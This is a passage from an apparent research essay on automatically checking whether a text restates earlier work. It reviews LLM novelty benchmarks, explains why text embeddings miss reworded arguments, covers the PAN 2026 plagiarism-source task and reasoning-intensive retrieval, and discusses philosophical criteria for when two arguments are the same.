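The 89% recognition rate comes from pairs in which a model had deliberately reworded one text to produce the other, so it may not mean that the comparison step is nearly solved. In several larger benchmarks, models instead rate how novel a text is, but none of these benchmarks includes texts known to restate an earlier one. They differ mainly in where the correct answers come from.

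The earliest of these tests judged novelty by publication date. *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications* (Lin, Peng and Fang, 2024) introduced SchNovel, a set of 15,000 pairs of papers from six fields, with the papers in each pair published 2 to 10 years apart. The model reads the titles and abstracts and picks the more novel paper. The later paper always counts as the right answer, so a 2023 restatement of a 2013 paper would count as more novel than its source.

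GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, picked the later paper in 54% to 64% of cases, depending on the field, where guessing would give 50%. Lin and colleagues raised this to between 58% and 73% by also retrieving similar papers. They prompted the model to average the publication dates of those papers and treat a later average as a sign of novelty. This may well help a model guess a paper's date, but a text that repeats an old idea in current vocabulary would also tend to retrieve recent papers.

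*Is this Idea Novel?* describes RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 short research ideas derived from submissions to ICLR 2022 and 2023. Each idea has a novelty score from 1 to 5 based on peer reviewers' ratings. A model receives the idea and the titles and abstracts of related papers, 25 on average, and has to predict the score and explain it.

GPT-5 did best of the seven models in the original study, with a macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100. F1 combines how often a model is right when it gives a particular score with how many of the ideas that deserve that score it finds, and macro-F1 is the average over the five scores. A score of 1 means that everything in the idea already exists, and no model correctly identified any of the 15 test ideas with that score. The models mostly answered 3 or 4.

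The models' explanations, however, were much better than their scores. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known. A model can therefore list the overlaps with earlier work and still rate the idea as fairly novel. The list of overlaps may be more useful to a user than the score.

Newer models have changed this only slightly. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, reran the test with six configurations of GPT-5.6. The highest macro-F1 rose to 23.4, and the smallest average error was 0.874 points. A program that answered 3 every time would have a slightly smaller average error, 0.863, because most of the 277 test ideas have scores near the middle. It would match the reviewers' score 31% of the time, compared with 32% to 34% for GPT-5.6.

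Part of the disagreement may come from the benchmark. The reviewers had read whole papers, and their ratings covered significance as well as novelty, while the models were given a summary and some abstracts. The low scores therefore do not prove that the models cannot recognise an old idea.

RINoBench also leaves out many of the cases needed to test whether a checker catches restated arguments. It takes the related papers from each submission's own introduction and related-work section. If a reviewer objected that an idea had already appeared in a paper the submission did not cite, the supplied papers would not support the objection, and the benchmark's quality filter would exclude the idea. An author who restates an argument without knowing its source cannot cite it, so the filter tends to remove such submissions.

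*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also relies on reviewers but uses comments instead of a score. It contains 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a conference on natural language processing. The model reads the sentences in which a paper's authors describe what is new and writes positive, neutral and negative comments on the paper's novelty. Wu and colleagues then compare these comments with the reviewers'.

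The best of the 19 models covered only about 27% of the reviewers' points. A point counts as covered if its embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the embedding of a model comment. This measure could miss a comment that makes the same point in different words, so actual coverage may be higher.

NovBench also measures relevance, which is how well comments match the paper's description of its contribution. Human reviewers score 2.79 and GPT-4o scores 3.70. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower human score to reviewers drawing on their knowledge of the field rather than simply repeating the paper's claims. A high relevance score is therefore no evidence that a model would catch a reworded argument, since its author will usually describe it as new.

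A model scores higher on RINoBench and NovBench when it makes the same mistakes as the reviewers, as it does on Afzal and colleagues' test of agreement with reviewers. The resonance graph shows that expert reviewers can fail to notice when an argument restates an earlier one.

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) compared models directly with experts in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions that they reconstructed from 746 computer science papers. A model reads the earlier work that influenced one of those papers and writes five new questions. Two other models then judge whether any of the five is more original, less obvious or better at addressing a gap than the question its authors pursued.

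For 50 of these comparisons, two experts judged how non-obvious the questions were, without knowing which came from the model GPT-5.5.

| Judge | Prefers GPT-5.5's question | Prefers the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, but with the models in only 22% to 40%. The experts found many of GPT-5.5's questions narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues suspect that the model judges give higher scores to text that sounds as if it identifies a research gap.

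The comparison gives GPT-5.5 an advantage, because the best of its five questions is compared with a single question from the authors. This makes the experts' preference for the authors' questions more striking. Still, two experts and 50 comparisons are a small sample, and preferring one question to another is a different task from recognising a source. RQ-Bench shows that a model's impression of novelty is unreliable, which matters for a checker that relies on a model's overall verdict, but less for one that uses a model to check whether a particular earlier paper contains a particular claim.

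### The same ideas before and after a wider search

A novelty score also depends on which papers the judge has seen. Wang and colleagues generated ideas in 15 areas of machine learning, usually giving the generating model eight papers to work from. GPT-5.6 Luna then rated each idea's novelty from 1 to 5 against those eight papers. It also scored a sample of the ideas after searching the web for related work in up to three rounds. The table shows results for three commercial models. The results are ranges because Wang and colleagues selected the eight papers in five ways.

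| Model that wrote the ideas | Novelty against the eight papers | Novelty after a web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.65 to 3.84 | 2.53 to 2.87 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.09 to 3.43 | 2.27 to 2.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.37 to 3.49 | 2.27 to 2.60 |

The average score after a web search was lower in all 15 combinations of model and selection method, by 0.7 to 1.2 points. This could be because the search found earlier work that the eight papers did not cover, but the two scores also come from different prompts. The web-search prompt contains instructions to review strictly and a list of changes that normally do not count as novel, such as using a similar dataset. These would probably have lowered the scores even without new papers. Separating the two effects would require an experiment with the same prompt in both conditions.

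Wang and colleagues had four models write ideas with and without reasoning before they answered. Reasoning raised the average novelty against the supplied papers from 3.16 to 3.37. When novelty was scored after a web search, the average was slightly lower with reasoning (2.21) than without it (2.29), although that test covered only two topics and the difference may be due to chance. Reasoning may therefore make ideas differ more from the papers a model has just read without making them more novel relative to the literature as a whole.

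People also find it difficult to judge novelty against the wider literature. When three doctoral students rated 20 of the ideas this way, the average correlation between their rankings was only 0.14 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). They agreed moderately when they judged novelty against the supplied papers, with an average correlation of 0.42. Ratings with so little agreement are a weak standard for judging a checker. Texts with a known source avoid this problem because the correct answer does not depend on anyone's opinion.

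Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a web search can miss relevant studies and so make an idea look more novel than it is. To limit this, they instruct the model to search with close technical synonyms and tell it that the absence of identical wording does not justify the top score. They did not test whether these instructions help the model find a reworded source.

### A restatement that the search did find

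The search succeeded in a substantial share of cases in Gupta and Pruthi's controlled test. In one success they describe in detail, the source was *LongRecipe*, a 2024 paper by Hu and colleagues on training language models to handle longer texts. GPT-4o reworded it as a proposal called "Contextual Horizons" and renamed its three components.

| *LongRecipe* | Reworded proposal |
|---|---|
| Impactful token analysis | Dynamic sequence simulation |
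| Position index transformation | Adaptive positional encoding transformation |
| Training optimization strategies | Resource-aware optimization protocols |

The checker retrieved *LongRecipe*, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly concluded that the proposal was a reformulation with mainly cosmetic changes.

The reworded proposal still stated its subject, long contexts in language models, so a search on that subject could lead to the source. It also kept the source's figures. Both texts claim to extend a model's limit from about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) while training on only 30% of that length. Both also claim to cut computing needs by 85% and to finish in a day on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Claude cited these matching figures as evidence that the proposal was not developed independently.

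A reworded philosophical argument may keep the original's subject, as the administrative version of Singer's argument does, but it seldom contains figures like these. A model would have to recognise the source from the premises and how they support the conclusion.

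## Why text embeddings miss an argument restated in other words

Embedding search does not depend on shared words, yet OpenScholar missed all 36 reworded proposals that Gupta and Pruthi submitted to it. Part of the reason is how a model turns text into numbers and what its training rewards.

### From a text to one vector

To produce an embedding, a model splits the text into tokens and gives each token a starting vector, or list of numbers. A series of layers then updates each vector with information from other tokens in the text. The resulting vectors are contextual, so "charity" has a different vector in an essay on moral duty than in a guide to tax law.

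At this stage the text still has one vector per token. Pooling reduces them to a single vector, often by taking the average:

v = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Here h₁ to hₙ are the contextual vectors and n is the number of tokens. Other models keep only the last token's vector, which can carry information from all the tokens before it. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested one model of each type. DistilBERT, a small model, averages the vectors and produces 768 numbers. The larger Qwen3-Embedding-4B uses the last token's vector and produces 2,560. In their tests, the models read at most the first 350 and 512 tokens respectively, so any text after that could not affect the vector.

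The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the products gives u · v. Dividing by the vectors' lengths, |u| and |v|, leaves only the difference in direction.

A search engine computes and stores its documents' vectors in advance, so it can search millions of texts quickly. But this means the model must condense each document before anyone asks a question about it. Singer's essay gets the same vector whether a user later looks for the history of the Bengal crisis or for an argument about duty.

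### What the training pairs reward

Most embedding models learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. The training is contrastive, meaning that it moves the two texts of a pair closer together and pushes other texts away. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, use a common objective called InfoNCE. Without the weights they add for their own method, the loss for one query is

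L = −log [ exp(q · d⁺ / τ) / Σ exp(q · d / τ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | The loss, which training tries to make small |
| q | The query's vector |
| d⁺ | The vector of the document that belongs with the query |
| Σ | A sum over d⁺ and all the negatives, which are the documents that count as wrong answers |
| d | The vector of each document in that sum |
| τ | The temperature, a small number that magnifies differences in similarity |

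The fraction is the right document's share of the total score. If it is close to 1, the loss is close to 0 and the model learns little from the example.

The negatives are usually the documents paired with other queries in the same training batch. Suppose a batch has 128 documents and the temperature is 0.05. If the right document has a similarity of 0.6 to the query and the other 127 have 0.1, the loss is about 0.006. If one of the negatives also reaches 0.6, the loss rises to about 0.70, and the model must learn to distinguish that document from the right one. Researchers call such a document a hard negative.

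A model therefore learns whatever notion of relatedness its training pairs contain. SPECTER, a 2020 model for scientific papers, learns to treat a paper as related to the works it cites. If scholars of public administration and moral philosophers never cite each other, SPECTER gets no direct signal that their papers are related. It may get an indirect signal, because both groups might cite the same economists, and the language model it is built on already associates "obliged" with "ought". But someone who unknowingly restates an argument doesn't cite the earlier version, so the pairs that would be most useful for training are also the most likely to be missing.

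Four features of this design can make a restated argument harder to find. Training favours topic over reasoning, one vector has to represent many claims, small changes in logic may barely change the vector, and the number of dimensions limits which sets of documents a query can return together.

### Topic words outweigh reasoning

Words that show how an argument works, such as "if", "unless" and "therefore", occur in texts on every subject, so they do little to distinguish the right document from 127 others chosen at random. A topic term such as "famine" or "adjacency matrix" may be enough to do so. Once matching by topic has brought the loss close to zero, further training does little to make the model encode which premise supports which conclusion. Training with hard negatives on the same topic can change this, but only if the right document differs from them in its reasoning.

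A search for the source of the administrative rewording may therefore rank reports on humanitarian financing above Singer's essay, even if those reports contain no argument about what rich households owe.

Embeddings can just as easily make a different argument look similar. A reply to Singer that rejects his conclusion will use his vocabulary and discuss his examples, so its embedding may well be closer to the essay's than the rewording's is.

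### One vector for many claims

If a 500-word passage states a principle in 25 words, those words supply about 5% of the vectors averaged to make the passage's embedding. The vectors for the other words can carry some of the principle's content, since they depend on context, but most of the passage may be about something else.

A simplified model shows why averaging emphasises the topic. In this model, each sentence's vector is the sum of a topic part, which all sentences on the subject share, and a part unique to that sentence. All the parts have the same length and are at right angles to one another. Two different sentences on the subject then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, compared with 1 for a sentence and itself.

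Averaging ten such sentences keeps the topic part at full length, because all ten share it, but shrinks each sentence's own part to a tenth. A query identical to one of the ten then has a similarity of 0.74 to the average, while a query on the same subject that matches none of them has a similarity of 0.67. The gap between a text that contains the claim and one that only shares its subject falls from 0.5 to 0.07.

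Real sentence vectors are less regular than those in this example. A model that uses the last token does not average at all, but it still has to fit the same ten claims into one vector. In a search through millions of passages, small differences in vocabulary could easily outweigh a gap as narrow as the one here.

### Small logical changes

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives examples in which similarity of wording does not match similarity of meaning. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same but have no words in common. Deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" removes one of eight words and reverses the advice.

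Removing "not" from a sentence can change the sentence's embedding, because the contextual vector of every remaining word may change. How far the embedding moves depends on training. If the training pairs seldom contrast a sentence with its negation, training does little to separate the two.

Singer's strong and moderate principles pose the same problem. They differ in only a few words, so a typical embedding model will probably give them very similar vectors. This is harmless in retrieval, where both versions should be among the candidates so that the comparison step can tell them apart, but it matters if a checker treats high cosine similarity as proof that an argument is old.

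Wikum and colleagues proved that a retrieval task can be very hard to learn when changing one word changes the right answer. In the task they constructed, the right documents depend on whether a query contains an odd or even number of keywords from certain hidden groups. Replacing "insulated" with "lightweight" in a query for a waterproof jacket can therefore make entirely different documents the right ones.

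A small neural network could solve this task perfectly, and a learner that can inspect individual training examples recovers the rule quickly. But a learner that has only aggregate statistics about the data would need exponentially many statistics to do noticeably better than chance, and standard training by gradient descent resembles this second learner under certain conditions. The proof shows that a good embedding model can exist even when ordinary training can't find it. Wikum and colleagues call the task contrived, though, and the proof doesn't show that philosophical qualifications behave like odd and even counts.

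### What a fixed number of dimensions rules out

The number of dimensions is the number of numbers in a vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that it limits which sets of documents a search can return. Take a collection of n documents and suppose that, for every possible set of k of them, some query should rank exactly those k at the top. Each document in the set must also score higher than every document outside it by at least 2γ. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

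d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof is geometric. Two queries that return different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so each needs a ball of radius γ to itself, and only a limited number of such balls fit into a space of d dimensions.

For a million documents and a required gap of 0.2 (γ = 0.1), embeddings need at least 12 dimensions for all pairs, 425 for all sets of 100, and 3,296 for all sets of 1,000. According to Weller and colleagues, most embeddings in web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096.

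This result is less relevant to restatements than it may seem. A restatement in the narrow sense usually has one source, and some query vector can always retrieve a single document if all vectors have length 1 and no two are identical. A query vector equal to the source's own vector has a similarity of 1 to the source and less to every other document. The theorem concerns every combination of documents, most of which nobody would want. It doesn't identify which combinations fail, and it doesn't cover searches that may return a few wrong documents or systems that keep several vectors per text.

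Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that, for sets of a fixed size, the number of dimensions need only grow with the logarithm of the collection's size. This holds even if the right documents must stand out from the rest almost as clearly as they could with unlimited dimensions. Weller and colleagues' formula also grows slowly with the number of documents and much faster with the size of the sets. However, both results assume ideal vectors, which a trained model may not produce.

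Weller and colleagues also built LIMIT, a test with 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X", each with two correct descriptions. The best embedding models had trouble finding even 20% of the correct descriptions in their top 100 results, while BM25 came close to a perfect score. On a version with only 46 descriptions, no embedding model placed both correct descriptions in its top 20 for every query. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that could read all 46 at once, answered every query correctly.

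Weller and colleagues showed that 12 dimensions are enough for the small version if a program adjusts the vectors directly, without a model that reads the text, so too few dimensions cannot explain the failure there. Wikum and colleagues reached the same conclusion for all 50,000 descriptions. With the document vectors of DistilBERT or Qwen3 held fixed, they could compute a vector for every query that ranked the right descriptions first. But when they trained Qwen3 on 700 of the queries, it learned those perfectly and then found only 6.8% of the right descriptions for new ones. Training did not teach the model to turn an unfamiliar query into the right vector.

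### Tracing machine-written papers to their sources

*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested lexical retrieval and embeddings on whole papers. PAN is a yearly series of shared tasks on plagiarism and authorship. Four language models wrote 200 papers, each blended from two to four sources, and the competing systems had to find those sources among 100,000 scientific articles. The prompts required paraphrasing and prohibited copying long passages, but they did not require new terminology.

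The main measure, nDCG@10, rewards a system for placing sources near the top of its first ten results. It starts from a sum over the ten positions:

DCG@10 = Σ (2^relᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

Here i is an article's position and relᵢ is its relevance, which is 0 if the article is not a source. The logarithm reduces the credit for lower positions. Dividing the sum by the highest sum any ordering could achieve gives nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1.

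When a model blends three sources into a paper, the source it added last has a relevance of 2 and the other two have 1, because less of the earlier sources shows in the final text. A system that ranks the last-added source first and misses the other two scores 0.73. If it ranks that source tenth instead, it scores 0.21.

The table also includes a second set of 543 papers that the model GPT-OSS wrote in a single step from three sources each. Its figures come from a corrected edition, which Greiner-Petter and colleagues issued because the original contained invalid queries.

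| Method | nDCG@10, main set | Sources in top 100, main set | nDCG@10, single-step set | Sources in top 100, single-step set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, whole paper | 0.553 | 78% | 0.477 | 73% |
| LinQ embeddings, whole paper | 0.391 | 73% | 0.450 | 79% |
| E5 embeddings alone | 0.385 | 68% | 0.443 | 79% |
| E5 embeddings with BM25 | 0.585 | 82% | 0.690 | 93% |
| BM25, paragraph by paragraph | 0.626 | returned only 10 | 0.699 | returned only 10 |
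| Winning hybrid, sentence by sentence | 0.799 | 96% | not run | not run |

On the main set, BM25 clearly beat the embeddings. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute this to technical terms. Nearly all the papers are in physics and computer science, where such terms often survive heavy paraphrasing. A long paper contains many of them, and together they can identify a source.

The selection of papers also helped these methods, so their results probably overstate how well they would do on machine-written papers in general. The four models produced 898 usable papers. After a filter on length, two other language models scored the remaining papers, partly on how many searchable traces of their sources they retained. Another model used those scores to pick 50 papers from each generator, favouring those whose sources were recoverable but not obvious.

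The single-step papers did not go through this selection, and on them BM25's lead over LinQ almost disappeared. LinQ also found more sources in its top 100 than BM25 did. The selection may not be the only reason for the change, because the two sets also differ in their generators and in how the models combined the sources. Some single-step papers may retain so little of a source that no method could trace it, so Greiner-Petter and colleagues prefer a measure that depends only on the first true source in the results (the average of 1 divided by its position). BM25 scores 0.570 and LinQ 0.558 on this measure.

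The winning system uses every sentence of a suspicious paper as a separate query. It searches whole articles with BM25 and individual paragraphs with embeddings, then adds up the results. Its developers found that single sentences worked better than any longer query, up to the whole paper, as one would expect if averaging hides individual claims. But BM25 also improved, from 0.553 to 0.626, when another team split the papers into paragraphs, so part of the benefit does not come from embeddings. The winners had also tuned their settings on 200 practice papers. They did not submit code, so there is no result for their system on the single-step papers.

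A short philosophical argument contains far fewer distinctive words for lexical retrieval to match. Singer's principle consists of ordinary words such as "prevent", "bad" and "ought", which carry little weight in BM25, and the administrative version replaces most of them. A four-sentence argument is also far less likely to keep a rare term when reworded than a paper of several thousand words.

Some philosophical texts contain rare terms. Searching for "ideal observer" would quickly turn up the literature on that theory, and if a philosopher names opponents, those names are further clues. But someone who arrives at an old argument independently will not know the term its first author coined.

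### Searching for shared reasoning

In the competition, a paper and its sources had the same subject. Some tests instead require a search engine to find texts that share a line of reasoning. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes this as retrieval in which a document's relevance depends on hidden inferential links.

BRIGHT, a widely used benchmark of this type, includes three tasks about mathematical theorems. In two of them, the system is given a problem and has to find solved problems that use the same theorem. One of these takes its queries from mathematics competitions. In the third, the system has to find a relevant theorem statement. A problem about seating guests and another about colouring maps may depend on the same theorem, although their vocabulary is entirely different.

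The table gives nDCG@10 multiplied by 100. The scores for Qwen3 come from *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) and the others from Luo and colleagues.

| Search method | Competition problems | Other problems | Theorem statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 6.2 | 10.4 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B, general purpose | 3.2 | 16.4 | 22.5 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large, general purpose | 8.5 | 23.5 | 11.7 |
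| ReasonIR-8B (2025), trained for reasoning | 14.7 | 31.9 | 27.2 |
| DIVER-4B (2025), trained for reasoning | 10.7 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| AURA-4B (2026), reasons before embedding | 17.0 | 43.2 | 43.3 |

Embedding models trained for reasoning do much better than general-purpose ones on two of the tasks, so the general-purpose models fall short partly because of how they were trained. ReasonIR's training data, for example, pair difficult queries with hard negatives. Competition problems remain difficult for every method in the table.

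AURA, a system by Luo and colleagues, writes out a few steps of reasoning about the query and then embeds them together with the query. By the tenth step, the vectors for more than half of the queries separated right documents from wrong ones less well than they had at an earlier step. AURA therefore estimates when to stop, and uses 2.8 steps on average.

Reasoning can also help a lexical search. When GPT-4 expanded the queries, BM25's score on theorem statements rose from 4.9 to 20.8, probably because the expanded query often named the theorem or used its terms. But on competition problems, it fell from 6.2 to 3.9. The quality of the rewriting also matters. When a small Qwen3 model replaced GPT-4, none of the four search methods Luo and colleagues tried improved on average.

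*INF-X-Retriever*, which pairs its retriever with a component called Query Aligner, has the highest score on the theorem tasks. Its developers reported an average of 57.7 in December 2025, compared with about 34.5 for AURA. A novelty checker could similarly have a model identify what an argument depends on before searching. For the administrative rewording, this could produce a query in philosophical terms, which OpenNovelty's rules discourage.

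Wikum and colleagues used the same three tasks to compare the recall that the document vectors allow with the recall that a trained model achieves. They measured recall in a list exactly as long as the number of correct documents.

| Task | Best query vectors, computed from the answers | Qwen3, trained, new queries | One vector per token, trained, new queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMIT | 100% | 7% | 100% |
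| BRIGHT, competition problems | 100% | 31% | 6% |
| BRIGHT, other problems | 100% | 21% | 8% |
| BRIGHT, theorem statements | 100% | 30% | 4% |

The 100% figures do not show that the document vectors record which theorem a solution uses. The program that computed the query vectors was given the right answers and searched for a direction that ranked them first. With few right documents and thousands of dimensions, such a direction usually exists even if the document vectors record only the topic.

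The last column shows results for a model that keeps a vector for every token and matches each token of the query with the most similar token in the document. This model solves LIMIT almost completely, because the query names something that appears in the right descriptions. It helps very little on the theorem tasks, where there may be no matching term. Keeping more vectors per text therefore addresses the detail lost in pooling, but it doesn't make the model sensitive to reasoning.

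Wikum and colleagues trained on only 53 to 135 queries per theorem task and tested on 23 to 59. They acknowledge that the gap is partly due to their training setup, and more training examples might narrow it.

The theorem tasks are an indirect guide for philosophy. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) leaves them out of an extended version of BRIGHT because they rely heavily on specialised notation or formal logic. Two problems that use the same theorem are also closer to structural analogues than to restatements, since they apply the same reasoning to different subjects. A reworded argument that keeps its subject, as Singer's does in the administrative version, should be easier to find.

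### Where embeddings do bridge vocabularies

Embeddings handle plain synonyms much better than lexical retrieval does. Weller and colleagues rewrote the 46 descriptions, replacing the things people like with synonyms, so that "glasses" became "spectacles". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while that of Qwen3's embeddings fell by 38.9%. These were established synonyms for everyday things and will have appeared often in training data, whereas "Retention constitutes non-compliance" is not an established way to say "it is wrong not to give the money away".

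An example closer to restated ideas comes from psychology, where Wulff and Mata (2025) used embeddings to find scales that measure the same thing under different names. A scale is a set of questionnaire items, and two scales with different names may contain nearly the same questions. Embeddings suit this comparison because an item is usually one short statement, so pooling averages away little detail. Items also have little inferential structure, whereas two arguments can support different conclusions with the same statements.

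A checker can create similar conditions by embedding each premise separately and comparing it with single sentences or short passages. Singer's principle would then no longer share one vector with the rest of his essay. This method needs a larger index and produces many more partial matches, since a single premise may occur in dozens of unrelated arguments. The checker would therefore have to look for candidates that match several premises at once.

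Longer lists of candidates would also help. On PAN's main set, LinQ's embeddings placed 45% of the sources in the top 10 and 73% in the top 100. On the single-step papers, the figures were 53% and 79%. In each set, more than a quarter of the sources ranked between 11th and 100th, so a checker that compares only its ten best candidates would miss them.

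## When two differently worded arguments are the same argument

A longer list of candidates helps only if the comparison step can identify which of them contains the argument, and that requires a criterion for when two arguments are the same. The verdicts on the three pairs from moral philosophy relied on judgement alone. The administrative rewording makes the same argument as Singer's essay, the arguments from his strong and moderate principles are different, and it is disputed whether the dilemmas about the gods and the ideal observer are the same argument. A good criterion should reproduce the first two verdicts and show what the third depends on.

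Philosophers have proposed such criteria mainly for sentences and scientific theories. The table lists them roughly from strict to loose and applies each to the three pairs.

| What has to be the same | Administrative rewording | Singer's two principles | The two dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of each sentence | Doubtful | No match | No match |
| The structure of each sentence, with equivalent parts | No match | No match | No match |
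| The circumstances in which each premise and the conclusion are true | Match | Depends on whether the principles are true | Depends on whether the dilemmas succeed |
| The whole set of claims, after translation that preserves meaning | Match | No match | No match |
| The whole set of claims, after any consistent translation | Match | Match | Match |
| The abstract pattern | Match | Match | Match |

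### Synonymous sentences

Synonymy is a hard test to apply to the administrative rewording. Distress can be milder than suffering, and a "clinical requirement" might be a routine blood test. The criterion needs a more exact definition before it can be used to decide such cases.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a criterion for when differently worded sentences mean the same thing, which he called intensional isomorphism. He started from L-equivalence. Two expressions are L-equivalent if the rules of the language alone guarantee that they agree, as with "bachelor" and "unmarried man". This is too weak for reports of belief, because someone can accept a sentence and reject an L-equivalent one if they haven't noticed the connection. Carnap therefore also compared how the sentences are constructed. In the broad definition quoted by nLab, an online reference work, two sentences are intensionally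 isomorphic if their corresponding elements are L-equivalent. According to Church's *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief* (1954), Carnap's analysis implies that two sentences express the same belief exactly when they are isomorphic.

The administrative rewording fails this test because Singer's conclusion combines a negation with a verb (*not giving* money away), while the rewording has the single noun "retention". Even "It's windy and rainy" and "It's rainy and windy" fail, because their first elements are not equivalent.

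Benson Mates objected that the criterion is still not strict enough for belief. Suppose "Giving is a duty" and "Giving is an obligation" are isomorphic. Nobody doubts that whoever believes giving is a duty believes giving is a duty, but someone could doubt that whoever believes giving is a duty believes giving is an obligation. Yet these two claims are also isomorphic, so by Carnap's criterion they express the same belief. Hilary Putnam responded by also requiring the same logical form, which separates the two claims because only the first repeats a sentence.

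If two sentences count as different whenever a reader could believe one and not the other, hardly any rewording counts as a restatement, because a reader can always fail to notice that two words mean the same thing. A novelty check is about what a text contributes, so it can ignore doubts that a reader could settle with a dictionary.

### Equivalence premise by premise

Comparing whole premises avoids the trouble with word order and negation. Two arguments then match if each premise of one is equivalent to a premise of the other, and their conclusions are equivalent too. (Amgoud and David have defined the equivalence of arguments formally, for arguments already written in logic.)

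The usual test of equivalence, whether two statements are true in the same possible circumstances, is too coarse. Necessary truths hold in all circumstances, so the test treats them all as equivalent. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular", a pair from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), pass the test although they are about different things. A concept is hyperintensional if it distinguishes between necessarily equivalent statements such as these.

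The problem is worse in moral philosophy. Many philosophers think that a basic moral principle is necessarily true if it is true at all, and necessarily false otherwise. If they are right, Singer's strong and moderate principles are equivalent if both are true or both are false. Because the moderate principle follows from the strong one, they differ only if the moderate principle is true and the strong one is false. A checker would therefore have to determine which of Singer's principles are true before it could tell them apart.

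Two statements are purely logically equivalent if each follows from the other by the rules of logic alone. This standard does separate the two principles, but the administrative rewording would no longer match, because no rule of logic connects "suffering" with "distress".

One repair is to compare topics as well. In two-component semantics, the content of a statement P is a pair ⟨W, T⟩, where W is the set of possible circumstances in which P is true and T is P's topic. The statements about arithmetic and triangles have the same W but different T. Singer's principle and its administrative version plausibly share both, while the two dilemmas differ in topic even if both succeed. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the criticism that the theory does not define when two simple statements have the same topic. Someone still has to decide whether "subsistence requirements"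 and "food and shelter" are one topic or two.

The criteria also do not form a single scale. Lois Lane can know that Clark Kent is in New York without knowing that Superman is, so "knows" separates these two statements. "Because" does not, since if Clark is there because he loves a museum, Superman is there for the same reason. "Because" separates other pairs that "knows" does not. Lois knows that Clark loves the museum exactly when she knows that the sentence "Clark loves the museum" is true. But the sentence is true because he loves the museum, whereas he does not love the museum because he loves the museum.

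Timothy Williamson thinks such intuitions are unreliable. "Vera is a vixen because she is a female fox" sounds right and the reverse sounds wrong, but he treats "vixen" and "female fox" as synonyms, so on his view the difference cannot lie in the content. His critics dispute both his psychology and his account of conditionals. Fine (2026), in *Hyperintensionality*, recalls working on the older approach for 20 years before concluding that it wasn't good enough. Whoever is right, a reworded argument can seem to explain more than the original simply because its terms are more familiar.

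### Translating one theory into another

Philosophers of science ask a similar question about theories. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall, 2018) begins with an easy case, the English translation of Newton's *Principia*, which presents the same theory as the Latin original. Clark Glymour extended this idea from languages to technical vocabularies. He required equivalent theories to be definitionally equivalent, which means that the terms of each can be defined using the terms of the other so that, once these definitions are added to both theories, they have the same consequences.

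Barrett and Halvorson, in *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence*, illustrate this with group theory, the algebra of operations such as addition. One version of the theory has a symbol e for the element that changes nothing, which is 0 in addition. Another version has a symbol for the inverse of each element instead (−5 is the inverse of 5). Each can define what it lacks:

x⁻¹ = y if and only if x · y = e and y · x = e

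x = e if and only if, for every z, z · x = z and x · z = z

The dot stands for the operation. With these definitions added, the two versions imply the same statements.

The idea applies well to reworded arguments. A dictionary for the administrative text might define "discretionary balance" as money a household does not need for necessities. Translating the text with a complete dictionary of this kind produces Singer's argument.

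But the formal criterion does not require the dictionary to be correct. "Every rich household is obliged to give" and "No rich household is bound to give" are opposites in ordinary English, yet defining "bound" as "not obliged" turns each into the other. Barrett and Halvorson describe a similar pair of miniature theories. Both say that exactly one thing exists, but in one theory it has a property p, and in the other it lacks p. Reading p as "not p" translates each theory into the other. Definitional equivalence rules this pair out because both theories use the same symbol, so no added definitions can reconcile them. It does not rule out such a pair when the second theory uses a new word, as a restatement does.

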